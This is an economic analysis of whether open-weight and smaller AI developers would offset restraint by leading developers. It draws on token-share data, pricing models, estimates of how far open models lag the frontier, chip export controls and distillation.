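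Some early users of a model are especially loyal to it. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40 percent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active five months later, a far higher share than among later starters. The researchers suggest that these early users had found the first model able to do a particular job and had built their work around it. Some DeepSeek users left and then came back, apparently after trying alternatives.

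Changing the model in a configuration file is easy, but the rest of the move can be expensive. Taboga lists the costs of moving conversation histories, permissions, connections to other software and tests designed for a particular model. Banks, hospitals and public agencies may also need a supplier that accepts legal liability, and downloaded weights don't come with one. Large enough savings can outweigh these costs. The startup Lindy reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

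Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that buyers across the whole market would have saved about 25 billion dollars in 2025 by switching from closed models, whose weights are private, to open-weight models whenever these were cheaper and scored at least as well on standard tests. The estimate leaves out reliability, trust and the cost of switching, which could make it rational to stay with a closed model.

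Such loyalty makes buyers less likely to switch when prices change, but it does less to prevent switching when a leading developer refuses to serve them. A company that pays several times the price of an open-weight model to avoid the trouble of moving would probably switch if the alternative were to stop using AI. Even buyers who had ignored cheaper offers for years could therefore switch at high rates after a refusal.

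Routing software makes partial switching easier by sending each request to the cheapest model likely to answer it well. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses hypothetical prices to show that if a leading model costs 25 times as much as a small one, a firm can cut its bill by a factor of about 11 by sending the leading model only 5 percent of its requests. The saving shrinks considerably if the hard requests are much longer. A firm that already uses routing has less routine work left to move when a leading developer holds back, and open-weight and smaller providers may be unable to do the rest.

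### Shares of tokens and revenue

Closed models accounted for an average of 80 percent of tokens on OpenRouter in Nagle and Yue's data, but more than 95 percent of revenue, because they cost about six times as much per token. If customers buy 80 closed-model tokens at a price of 6 and 20 open-model tokens at a price of 1, 96 percent of their spending goes to closed models.

Estimates of the open-weight share of tokens in 2025 differ, even though they all use data from OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues put it at about a third late in the year. Demirer and colleagues found that it rose from 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. They attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI. Open-weight providers can therefore lose share as quickly as they gain it.

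The leaders' share of tokens then fell much further in 2026. The table uses Taboga's estimates for the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | Four leading US developers' closed models (trillion tokens) | All other models (trillion tokens) | Four developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

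The other 77 percent in July 2026 included both closed models from other companies and open-weight models, some of which the four developers had released themselves.

Most of the other models' growth cannot have come from existing customers leaving the four developers. Between January and July 2026, weekly use of the other models grew by 42 trillion tokens, about nine times the four developers' total weekly sales in January. The four developers' sales nearly tripled over the same period. Some of the new work might otherwise have gone to them, but their falling share doesn't show how much.

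There is no comparable revenue figure for 2026. If the four developers' tokens still cost six times as much as the others', their 23 percent of tokens would bring in about 64 percent of revenue. Neither token share nor revenue share is an ideal measure of the offset in services, because token share counts a thousand tokens of role-play the same as a thousand tokens of difficult programming, while revenue share gives extra weight to whatever is expensive.

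OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Most are app developers, many of them at startups. Demirer and colleagues found that programming made up nearly half of recent use, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of all use comes from outside the United States. People who choose a marketplace with hundreds of models are probably more willing to switch than a hospital with a yearly contract or someone who talks to ChatGPT every day. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under one percent of the market for running language models. Its figures also exclude open-weight models that people run on their own computers, so the leaders' share of all AI use could be higher or lower than their share on OpenRouter.

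### Freezing a model instead of withdrawing it

When a leading developer slows its research, its customers can keep using its current models, so open-weight and smaller providers attract them only as those providers' own models improve.

In a simple economic model, every buyer needs one unit of AI work. The fringe's AI model and the leader's both cost nothing to run. Competition has driven the price of the fringe's model down to its cost, so it is free. The leader's model is higher in quality by a gap G. Buyers differ in their taste for quality, t, which is the amount in dollars they would pay for one more unit of quality. Tastes are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

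If the leader charges a price p, a buyer chooses its model when the extra quality is worth more than the price, so when tG is greater than p. This is true of everyone whose taste is above p ÷ G, which gives:

leader's share = 1 − p ÷ G

leader's profit = p × (1 − p ÷ G)

Profit is highest when p is G ÷ 2. The leader then serves half the buyers and earns G ÷ 4 per buyer in the market. With a gap of 8, it charges 4 dollars and earns 2 dollars per buyer in the market.

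Now the leader freezes its model, and the fringe improves until the gap is 4. The leader cuts its price to 2 dollars, which halves its profit to 1 dollar per buyer, but it still serves half the market. It keeps this share as long as it has any lead, and loses all its customers at once when the fringe overtakes it.

Until then, the freeze costs the leader money but brings the fringe no extra customers or revenue to spend on faster research. If the leader had withdrawn its model instead, half the buyers would have moved to the fringe immediately. The fringe would have fully offset the lost services, because everyone in this example keeps using AI and the fringe can serve them all. With the original gap of 8, the leader's former customers would have been worse off by an average of 2 dollars each.

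The leader in the example keeps a steady share only if it cuts its price, but Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale. If the leader holds its price at 4 dollars, its share falls to a third when the gap shrinks to 6, and to zero when the gap reaches 4, even though the fringe's model is still clearly worse.

If the leader's model costs 2 dollars more to run per unit of work, the leader wins 37.5 percent of buyers at its most profitable price when the gap is 8, and 25 percent when the gap is 4. The fringe therefore gains customers gradually as the gap narrows.

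The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* models a similar division of the market, in which buyers who gain little from AI take the cheap open-weight model and those who gain a lot stay with the premium one. In the paper, the leader's best response to open-weight competition is to lower prices for the buyers in between.

Usage data show that buyers differ widely in how much quality they want. Demirer and colleagues rated models on a combined index of test results. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but half of all tokens came from models at or below about 0.44, and only a tenth from models above about 0.6. On average, the models used for programming were the most capable and those used for translation the least. Many customers could therefore ignore a freeze at the frontier for some time, since they had already chosen not to pay for frontier models.

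A leader that freezes alone is in a worse position. Buyers who care most about quality will compare its model with those of other leaders, which may soon be better. None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025, which together accounted for about 60 percent of its use, existed that February. A lone leader could lose its most demanding customers within months, mostly to other leaders, long before an open-weight model overtakes it. If all the leaders froze, they would face only the slower threat from open-weight and smaller providers.

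### After DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests, and Taboga reports that it cost $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for the preview version of o1. A year later, the four leading American developers' share of tokens had slipped only from 64 to 62 percent, while their sales had grown more than thirteenfold. This suggests that buyers care about more than price and test scores.

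Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked third on a widely used index of model capability but was much less of a bargain. Its price per token was 60 percent of that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for input and half for output, but it used about twice as many tokens as a typical model on the same tests. Taboga calculates that running those tests cost 29 percent less with K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 percent less than with Claude Fable 5. K3 was also less than half as fast as either model.

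The drop in the leaders' share to 23 percent is weak evidence of K3's effect, because that figure covers a week that began only four days after K3's release, and most of the decline must have happened earlier. In the first days after the release, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all, so buyers who were willing to switch could not all do so immediately.

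Stock prices give some idea of which companies investors expected to lose out. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value as markets reacted to R1, because investors feared that cheaper AI would need fewer chips. When K3 appeared, Nvidia fell by less than 5 percent. The heaviest losses were at two Chinese developers of open-weight models, Zhipu AI (35 percent) and MiniMax (17 percent). Contracts linked to the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5 and 2 percent respectively.

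Taboga concludes that K3 mainly threatened companies that sold similar models without the products, customer relationships and computing capacity of the American leaders. If he is right, a strong new open-weight model takes many of its customers from other open-weight models, just as a new Claude model takes them from an older one. The total output of open-weight and smaller providers would then grow by less than the new model's sales.

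The evidence is weak, however. The contracts for OpenAI and Anthropic trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where prices may not be very informative. Both periods fell within an earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider revaluation of semiconductor stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga doesn't try to separate these influences or present the price changes as effects of the releases.

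### Limits on Chinese models

A government could reduce diversion by restricting which models buyers can switch to. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction for its state administration that July. In the United States, the proposed No Adversarial AI Act would, with some exceptions, stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from countries that the law treats as foreign adversaries. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, according to Taboga.

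Rules for government offices affect only a small part of the market, so a ban on private use would matter more. If such a ban halved the fringe's share in the main dominant-firm example, from 20 to 10 percent, and left the elasticities unchanged, the offset would fall from 29 to 17 percent. Each unit the leaders withheld would then reduce total use by more.

A ban meant to make restraint for safety more effective would also give the leaders more market power, and so more reason to restrict sales for profit. The elasticity of their residual demand would fall from 1.75 to 1.33, so a cut in output would be profitable at any margin below 75 percent, rather than only below 57 percent.

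Much of the harm from blanket bans would fall on buyers. Taboga warns that such bans would deprive Western firms of cheap models, reduce competitive pressure on domestic suppliers and perhaps slow the spread of AI. A large group of American technology companies, including most of the country's AI developers, made similar arguments in an open letter in July 2026. A private ban could also have prevented Hugging Face from using the Chinese model GLM 5.2 during the July cyberattack.

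Governments justify such limits mainly on security grounds, which apply more strongly to some uses than to others. Customers of a Chinese company's online service send it data that Chinese law may require it to share with the state. Running the same model on American computers sends the developer nothing, although the weights could still contain flaws or hidden behaviour. Taboga therefore recommends distinguishing online services from locally run models, and sensitive uses from ordinary business. A narrower rule of this kind would preserve most of the benefit to buyers but also leave most of the diversion in place.

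Even a complete American ban on Chinese models would reduce their use worldwide by less than it reduced their use in the United States, because Chinese providers that are short of chips could use the freed computing capacity to serve customers in other countries. Those customers could still turn to Chinese providers whenever a leading American developer held back.

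## How soon can other developers reach a capability that leaders withhold?

If all the leaders postpone a capability, the delay lasts only until another developer reaches it. In most estimates from 2026, the best open-weight models are three to ten months behind the leaders' public models, so a year-long pause would delay a capability by less than a year. Once an open-weight model exists, many companies can quickly start selling access to it, but training a better one is slower because it takes chips, money and staff that few developers have.

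### How the lag limits the delay

Suppose the leaders postpone a capability by T months, and the next developer would reach it g months after the leaders' original date. The capability first exists when the earlier of the two arrives:

world's delay = the smaller of T and g

If a leader withholds a capability for 12 months (T) and the follower is 4 months behind (g), the capability arrives only four months later than it otherwise would, and two thirds of the intended delay is lost. This happens even if the follower keeps to its old schedule, so the loss may be pure continuation.

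Restraint that lasts less than the lag delays the capability by its full length. If the lag g is four months, a three-month pause delays the capability by three months, while any month of pausing after the fourth sets the leaders back without delaying the capability further. In 2025, Amodei assumed a two-year lead and suggested spending six months on safety, which would have delayed the capability by the full six months with that lead but by only four with a four-month lead.

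For a leader that holds back alone, g is the distance to the nearest other leader, which can be close to zero. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that score within a point of each other on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Google released a slightly better model two weeks later, and OpenAI released one that was better still two weeks after that. If any one of these companies had withheld its February model for a year, another company would still have released a model with the same level of capability at most about two weeks later.

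The right value of g also depends on the form of restraint. Published estimates compare the dates on which models became available to the public, and those dates are the relevant ones if a leader withholds a finished model. If the leader slows its research instead, the relevant dates are when each company first has the capability internally. Suppose the public lag is four months, and the leader holds a finished model for three months before releasing it, while the follower holds its own for one. The follower then reaches the capability six months after the leader.

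### Estimates of the lag

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into an index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been clearly better. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025.

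The length of the lag depends on what "clearly better" means. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The lag is four months by that standard, but six if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score.

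Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and a simpler rule. He counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as an open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, whose score it matched. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

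The 64-day lag is the low point of a cycle. Open-weight models won't reach a capability just beyond Kimi K3.1 Pro's until the next strong release, and the lag grows in the meantime. If such releases came every 120 days, each 64 days behind at launch, the lag would range from 64 to 184 days and average about four months. Reports that a new open-weight model is "only two months behind" are therefore compatible with Epoch AI's longer estimate. The average is the better guide to how long a typical withheld capability would stay out of others' reach.

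Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla fitted separate trends to the two groups, in which this task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both trends continued, they would meet in roughly a year. That is a reason to distrust them as forecasts, since developers who mostly follow others' methods are unlikely to keep gaining at the same speed once they catch up. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

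The lag also varies by capability. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and several longer simulated attacks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as a Claude model released four months earlier, and on the longer attacks it matched one almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models had been catching up. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

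Kimi K3's lag behind the leading models varied by task. In July 2026 it beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The leading models reached the highest level of success, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine, for about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it for none.

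In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It did finish the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Whether this counts as reaching the capability depends on how reliable the user needs the model to be, and one success may be enough for an attacker who can try ten times.

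### Public tests and private ones

Developers can see the questions in a public test, and some of those questions may end up in a model's training data. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on 17 tests, eight of them at least partly private. For each test, it sets a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching each score and the first open model doing so. The lag in 2026 was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models to the tests more than the leaders do, or filter test questions out of their training data less carefully.

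CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found an even larger difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was about two months behind the frontier on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which was fixed in advance and includes non-public tests. On a well-known public programming test, DeepSeek's model solved 74 percent of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

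These scores alone don't prove that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public test, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as DeepSeek's model, with 73 percent on the public test and 41 percent on the private one. The private test may be harder and so better at separating strong models from middling ones. Either way, an easy test makes the lag look shorter than it is for difficult work.

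Other errors make open-weight models look less capable than they are. Testers often run an open-weight model through another company to keep private questions from leaking to the model's developer, and that company may run it slightly badly. AISI also thinks its own setup slightly underestimated what open-weight models can do.

The table applies the delay formula to these estimates, assuming that all the leaders hold back for 12 months and that the followers keep their pace.

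| Estimate | Basis | Lag | World's delay | Share of the 12 months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Index of many tests | 93 days | 3 months | 75% |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Index of many tests | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) | 4 to 6 months | 50–67% |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | 4.4 months | 63% |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 months | 42–67% |
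| CAISI, April 2026 | Five fields, some private tests | 8 months | 8 months | 33% |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests only | 8 to 10 months | 8 to 10 months | 17–33% |

All of these estimates measure how long open-weight models took to reach levels they have already reached, but restraint concerns capabilities that no follower has yet. If the leaders have just made an unusually large advance, the next gap may be longer than the last. AISI saw such a jump in cybersecurity in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make a similar jump.

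Researchers also disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models take half as long to match the first closed model of each era as they did in the era before. Both findings can be right, because followers may copy each breakthrough faster than the one before while the leaders keep improving on it.

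A lag of six to ten months is a more reasonable guess than three or four for the capabilities that leaders have most reason to withhold. These capabilities tend to involve long, difficult tasks, on which open-weight models do worse than their average scores suggest. Leaders also have these capabilities for some time before the public does.

### Selling access to a published model

Once a developer has published a model's weights, any company with suitable chips can sell access to it. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, compared what such hosts charged for Meta's Llama 3 models in 2024 with the cost of renting the chips. The prices were apparently less than twice the cost. Margins that thin suggest that a host that raised its prices much further would soon lose business to competitors.

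Such hosts already operate on a large scale. Cloutier and colleagues report that one of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. That was twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March, and almost five times the traffic of the whole OpenRouter marketplace in July.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the supply of that model no longer depends on one company's chips. When Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it was the only supplier, so the new subscribers it turned away for lack of chips could not get the model elsewhere. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, after which customers it turned away would be able to use any other company hosting the model.

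However, few people can run such a model themselves. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses 64 or more AI chips. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's large GB300 chips, and for several groups of machines to serve many customers. Tom's Hardware reports that on the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

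The value of g therefore depends on who needs the capability. A business that rents a hosted model may wait four months for a capability the leaders already had, while someone running a model on a home computer waits longer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

More hosting of existing models can't bring forward the date at which a new capability first exists.

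### Training a better model

A follower must train a new model to move that date. Epoch AI's estimates of the computation used to train individual models give some idea of the gap in resources. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative because their developers have not published how much they used.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training computation (trillion trillion operations) | Epoch AI's capability score |
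|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 | not rated |

OpenAI's GPT-5 took about seven times as much computation as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 50 times as much. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 half a year later, with roughly one percent of Grok 4's computation. V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5, both Chinese models, each took less than half the computation of GPT-4, a far weaker model from 2023. A shortage of chips does not stop a developer from reaching the level leaders had reached a year earlier.

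The table leaves out much of what a new model costs. A developer also needs chips for experiments, failed attempts and serving customers. Moonshot's revenue was running at about $300 million a year in June 2026, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, while Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion. This gap of around 200 to 1 makes it hard for Moonshot to fund development on the leaders' scale from sales, although investors can cover part of the difference.

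Staff are also scarce, and the leaders can afford large research teams. They keep many of their discoveries secret, so their methods spread mainly when employees change jobs or others have the same idea. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives this secrecy as one reason leaders can stay further ahead than a comparison of budgets would suggest.

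### Cheaper training and a ceiling on leaders

Pilz and colleagues theorize that capabilities spread because training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year. The cost falls as chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. Training a program to classify pictures with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017. By 2021 the cost had fallen to $5.

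Falling costs let more developers afford any given level of performance (the access effect). They also give every developer, including those that spend the most, more performance for the same money (the performance effect). In the paper's main example, a large investor is the first to reach a new capability. A mid-sized company reaches it later, and eventually an individual does too, but by then the large investor has reached a better one.

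A simple formula makes the time lag explicit. If the computation needed for a given result halves every h months, and the leader uses K times as much computation as the follower, then:

lag = h × log₂ K

With h at 6 months and K at 8, the follower needs three halvings and arrives 18 months after the leader. If neither budget changes, the lag stays at 18 months. The lag grows if the leader increases its spending faster than the follower, as leaders historically have. Pilz and colleagues cite a training cost of about $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4.

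The formula overstates the lag. In the best measurement that Pilz and colleagues cite, which is for image classification, the computation needed to reach a given performance halves every nine months. At that rate, DeepSeek would have needed about two years to match GPT-5 with one seventh of the computation. If CAISI's comparison is right, it took eight months, which implies a halving every three months. Methods for language models may be improving that quickly, or the speculative estimate of GPT-5's computation may be too high. DeepSeek may also have had help from the leaders' models, without which the lag would have been longer.

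Pilz and colleagues also describe how smaller developers catch up when performance reaches a ceiling. The performance effect fades for the leader, while the access effect continues for everyone else. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that spends more on the task gains almost nothing.

A leader that stops at some level out of caution creates the same situation. In the example, the follower still reaches that level 18 months after the leader did. Had the leader continued, it would have been another 18 months ahead by then. Restraint can thus close the gap even if the follower does not speed up.

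A voluntary ceiling binds only the developers who accept it. When the ceiling is technical, as in recognizing handwritten digits, nobody can do much better than 99 percent, but a follower that catches up with a restrained leader can go on to surpass it. The leader can still respond, because it has chips, and perhaps better methods, that it has not yet used. If it kept researching cheaper ways to train models during the pause, it may recover most of its lead soon after it resumes. If it stopped that research too, its only advantage when it resumes is a larger budget.

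### What chip export controls can change

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. These controls affect the training of new models more than the sale of access to finished models.

In the lag formula, halving a follower's computation adds one halving period to its lag. That would be nine months at the rate for image classification and about three months at the rate implied by DeepSeek's progress. Either delay is substantial compared with a lag of four to ten months. The delay is shorter if Chinese developers can rent chips abroad or buy good enough ones at home.

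Export controls on chips do little to limit the use of a Chinese model whose weights are public. American and European hosts can run it on the newest Nvidia chips, including those Nvidia may not sell in China, so buyers outside China can switch to it almost as easily as if there were no controls. The controls do limit Chinese developers' own online services, particularly for models whose weights stay private.

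They can also slow the next model indirectly. A developer short of chips has to divide them between serving customers and doing research. If it serves fewer customers itself, foreign hosts may earn the revenue that could have paid for its next training run.

Even perfect controls on China would not slow other followers. By Raschka's count of 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers had dropped out, the lag would have risen from about three months to six, and 12 months of restraint by the leaders would still have lost half its effect. Unlike Chinese developers, Amazon would have to obey any American law that limited how fast companies may develop AI.

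## How much does the followers' progress depend on the leaders?

Every estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier comes from years in which the leaders kept improving their models and selling access to them. Followers trained on the outputs of those models and copied the methods behind them. If the leaders held back, followers would have less to copy, so they would slow down too. ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese developers, who make most of the best open-weight models, are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. There is good evidence that the help matters, but much weaker evidence for those figures.

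### What followers take from leaders

ChinaTalk borrows the word "drafting" from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind and needs less effort to keep up. The most debated form is distillation, in which a follower trains a model on a leading model's responses to many questions or tasks.

Distillation saves followers money because they can train on a leader's finished solutions without paying for many of the failed attempts behind them. Those attempts are part of reinforcement learning, the source of much of a new model's skill, in which the model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. American developers use more than half of their computing resources for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

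A small amount of such data can teach a narrow skill. For *PassNet* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write code that makes AI programs run faster, kept 3,899 records of its better attempts, and trained a small open-weight model on them. The small model's score rose from 0.139 to 0.371, close to the frontier level of 0.410.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a very small model that could solve less than 1 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on questions and answers alone raised its score to 3 percent, while training on worked solutions from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models raised it to 52–55 percent. Worked solutions had a smaller advantage on a harder test, where the model scored 12–16 percent with them and 11 percent with answers alone.

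Followers also copy leaders' methods. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead and other developers work out what it did and reproduce it. They sometimes need very little information to do this. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to its performance within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details.

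Simply knowing that something can be done helps followers. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that without the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

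Followers also save money on training materials by waiting. Leaders pay high prices for new datasets and for training environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. The sellers often offer the same products to other developers months later for much less. ChinaTalk also lists theft, published research and conversations between researchers as ways followers benefit from leaders' work.

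Leaders also borrow from followers. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. Borrowing narrows the gap only to the extent that followers gain more from it than leaders do.

### An estimate of the lag without help

For the current lag, ChinaTalk uses a finding by Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For the value of distillation, it uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, which has three steps:

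1. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this advantage should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.
3. Distillation recovers about half of that lead, or 6.5 months.

Adding 6.5 months to the observed lag of about seven months gives an estimated lag of 13 to 14 months without distillation. According to ChinaTalk, the true figure is probably somewhat higher, because followers also benefit from the leaders' work in other ways. ChinaTalk also suggests that the American developers' lead may be about two months longer than release dates indicate, counting models they use only internally.

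80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also reports the IFP estimate and compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. This is consistent with the other figures, because a 16-fold advantage is four doublings of computing power. Each doubling therefore corresponds to 3.25 months, and recovering 6.5 months takes two doublings, or four times the computing power.

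Other sources convert computing power into time differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold computing advantage with one to two years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given test score halves every 2 or 2.9 months, depending on how the data are averaged. The table uses these rates in the lag formula, which multiplies the halving time by the number of doublings.

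| Source of the rate | Halving time (months) | Lag from a 16-fold gap (months) | Lag from a 5-fold gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, weighted average | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| MIRI, median | 2.9 | 12 | 7 |
| Implied by IFP | 3.25 | 13 | 8 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 3.6 to 7.2 | 14 to 29 | 8 to 17 |

MIRI's rates are probably too high for this purpose. They describe how few resources later models needed to reach a level that others had already reached, and some of those later models may have benefited from the leaders' work.

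The 16-fold gap is also open to question. 80,000 Hours describes it as a gap between the two countries, and ChinaTalk as a gap between their top developers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that the computing power in a single project is what matters. It put the national gap at only fivefold, and estimated that OpenAI held 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. At the IFP's rate, a fivefold gap would by itself explain the whole observed lag, leaving almost nothing for distillation to recover.

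For some startups, though, the gap may be more than 16-fold. Ho reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

The share recovered by distillation is the least certain step. IFP relied partly on experiments in which DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones. Ho guesses that distillation narrows the computing gap "several times", but he used results from the same experiments, so his agreement adds little evidence. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates a smaller effect. According to Hindustan Times, he thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

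The steadiness of the lag also does not settle how much the followers depend on the leaders, because it fits two explanations. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models would not stay a few months behind so consistently if their developers were innovating independently. Ho tentatively attributes the steady lag to a gap in computing power that has not changed much.

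Chinese developers would therefore probably be further behind without the leaders' models, but their lag could be anywhere from slightly longer than today's to about two years.

### What a year's restraint would gain

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that people deciding whether to slow down need to know what the gap would be after the slowdown. If the leaders delay a capability by 12 months and the followers stay seven months behind the leaders' original schedule, the followers reach it first and the world gains seven months. If the followers would need 13.5 months without help, the leaders still reach it first and the world gains all 12.

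In the second case, the offset is negative because the followers reach the capability 6.5 months later than if the leaders had carried on.

The longer lag would not apply at once, because followers could keep learning from models the leaders had already released. Applying what they learn takes time, and Ho notes that even a developer that knew exactly how a new model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distill gives them lasting gains. A later pause would not reverse those gains.

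Existing models probably help most with capabilities just beyond the current frontier. If they still provided half the usual benefit, the followers' lag would be about 10 months, and a year of restraint would gain the world about 10 months. A very short pause would hardly affect the followers, because they would still be catching up with the last release when the next one appeared.

Amodei says in his September essay that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes the passage and asks how large a lead would be enough. Drafting loosens this limit but doesn't remove it, since the lead that matters is the one the Americans would have during the slowdown. With an unaided lag of 13.5 months, a two-year pause would still gain only 13.5 months.

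### Slower research or later releases

Leaders can deprive followers of new models either by slowing their own research or by finishing a model and keeping it private. The table compares the two, counting months from when the leaders would otherwise have built and released a capability. It assumes that followers reach the capability seven months after its release or after 13.5 months on their own, whichever comes first.

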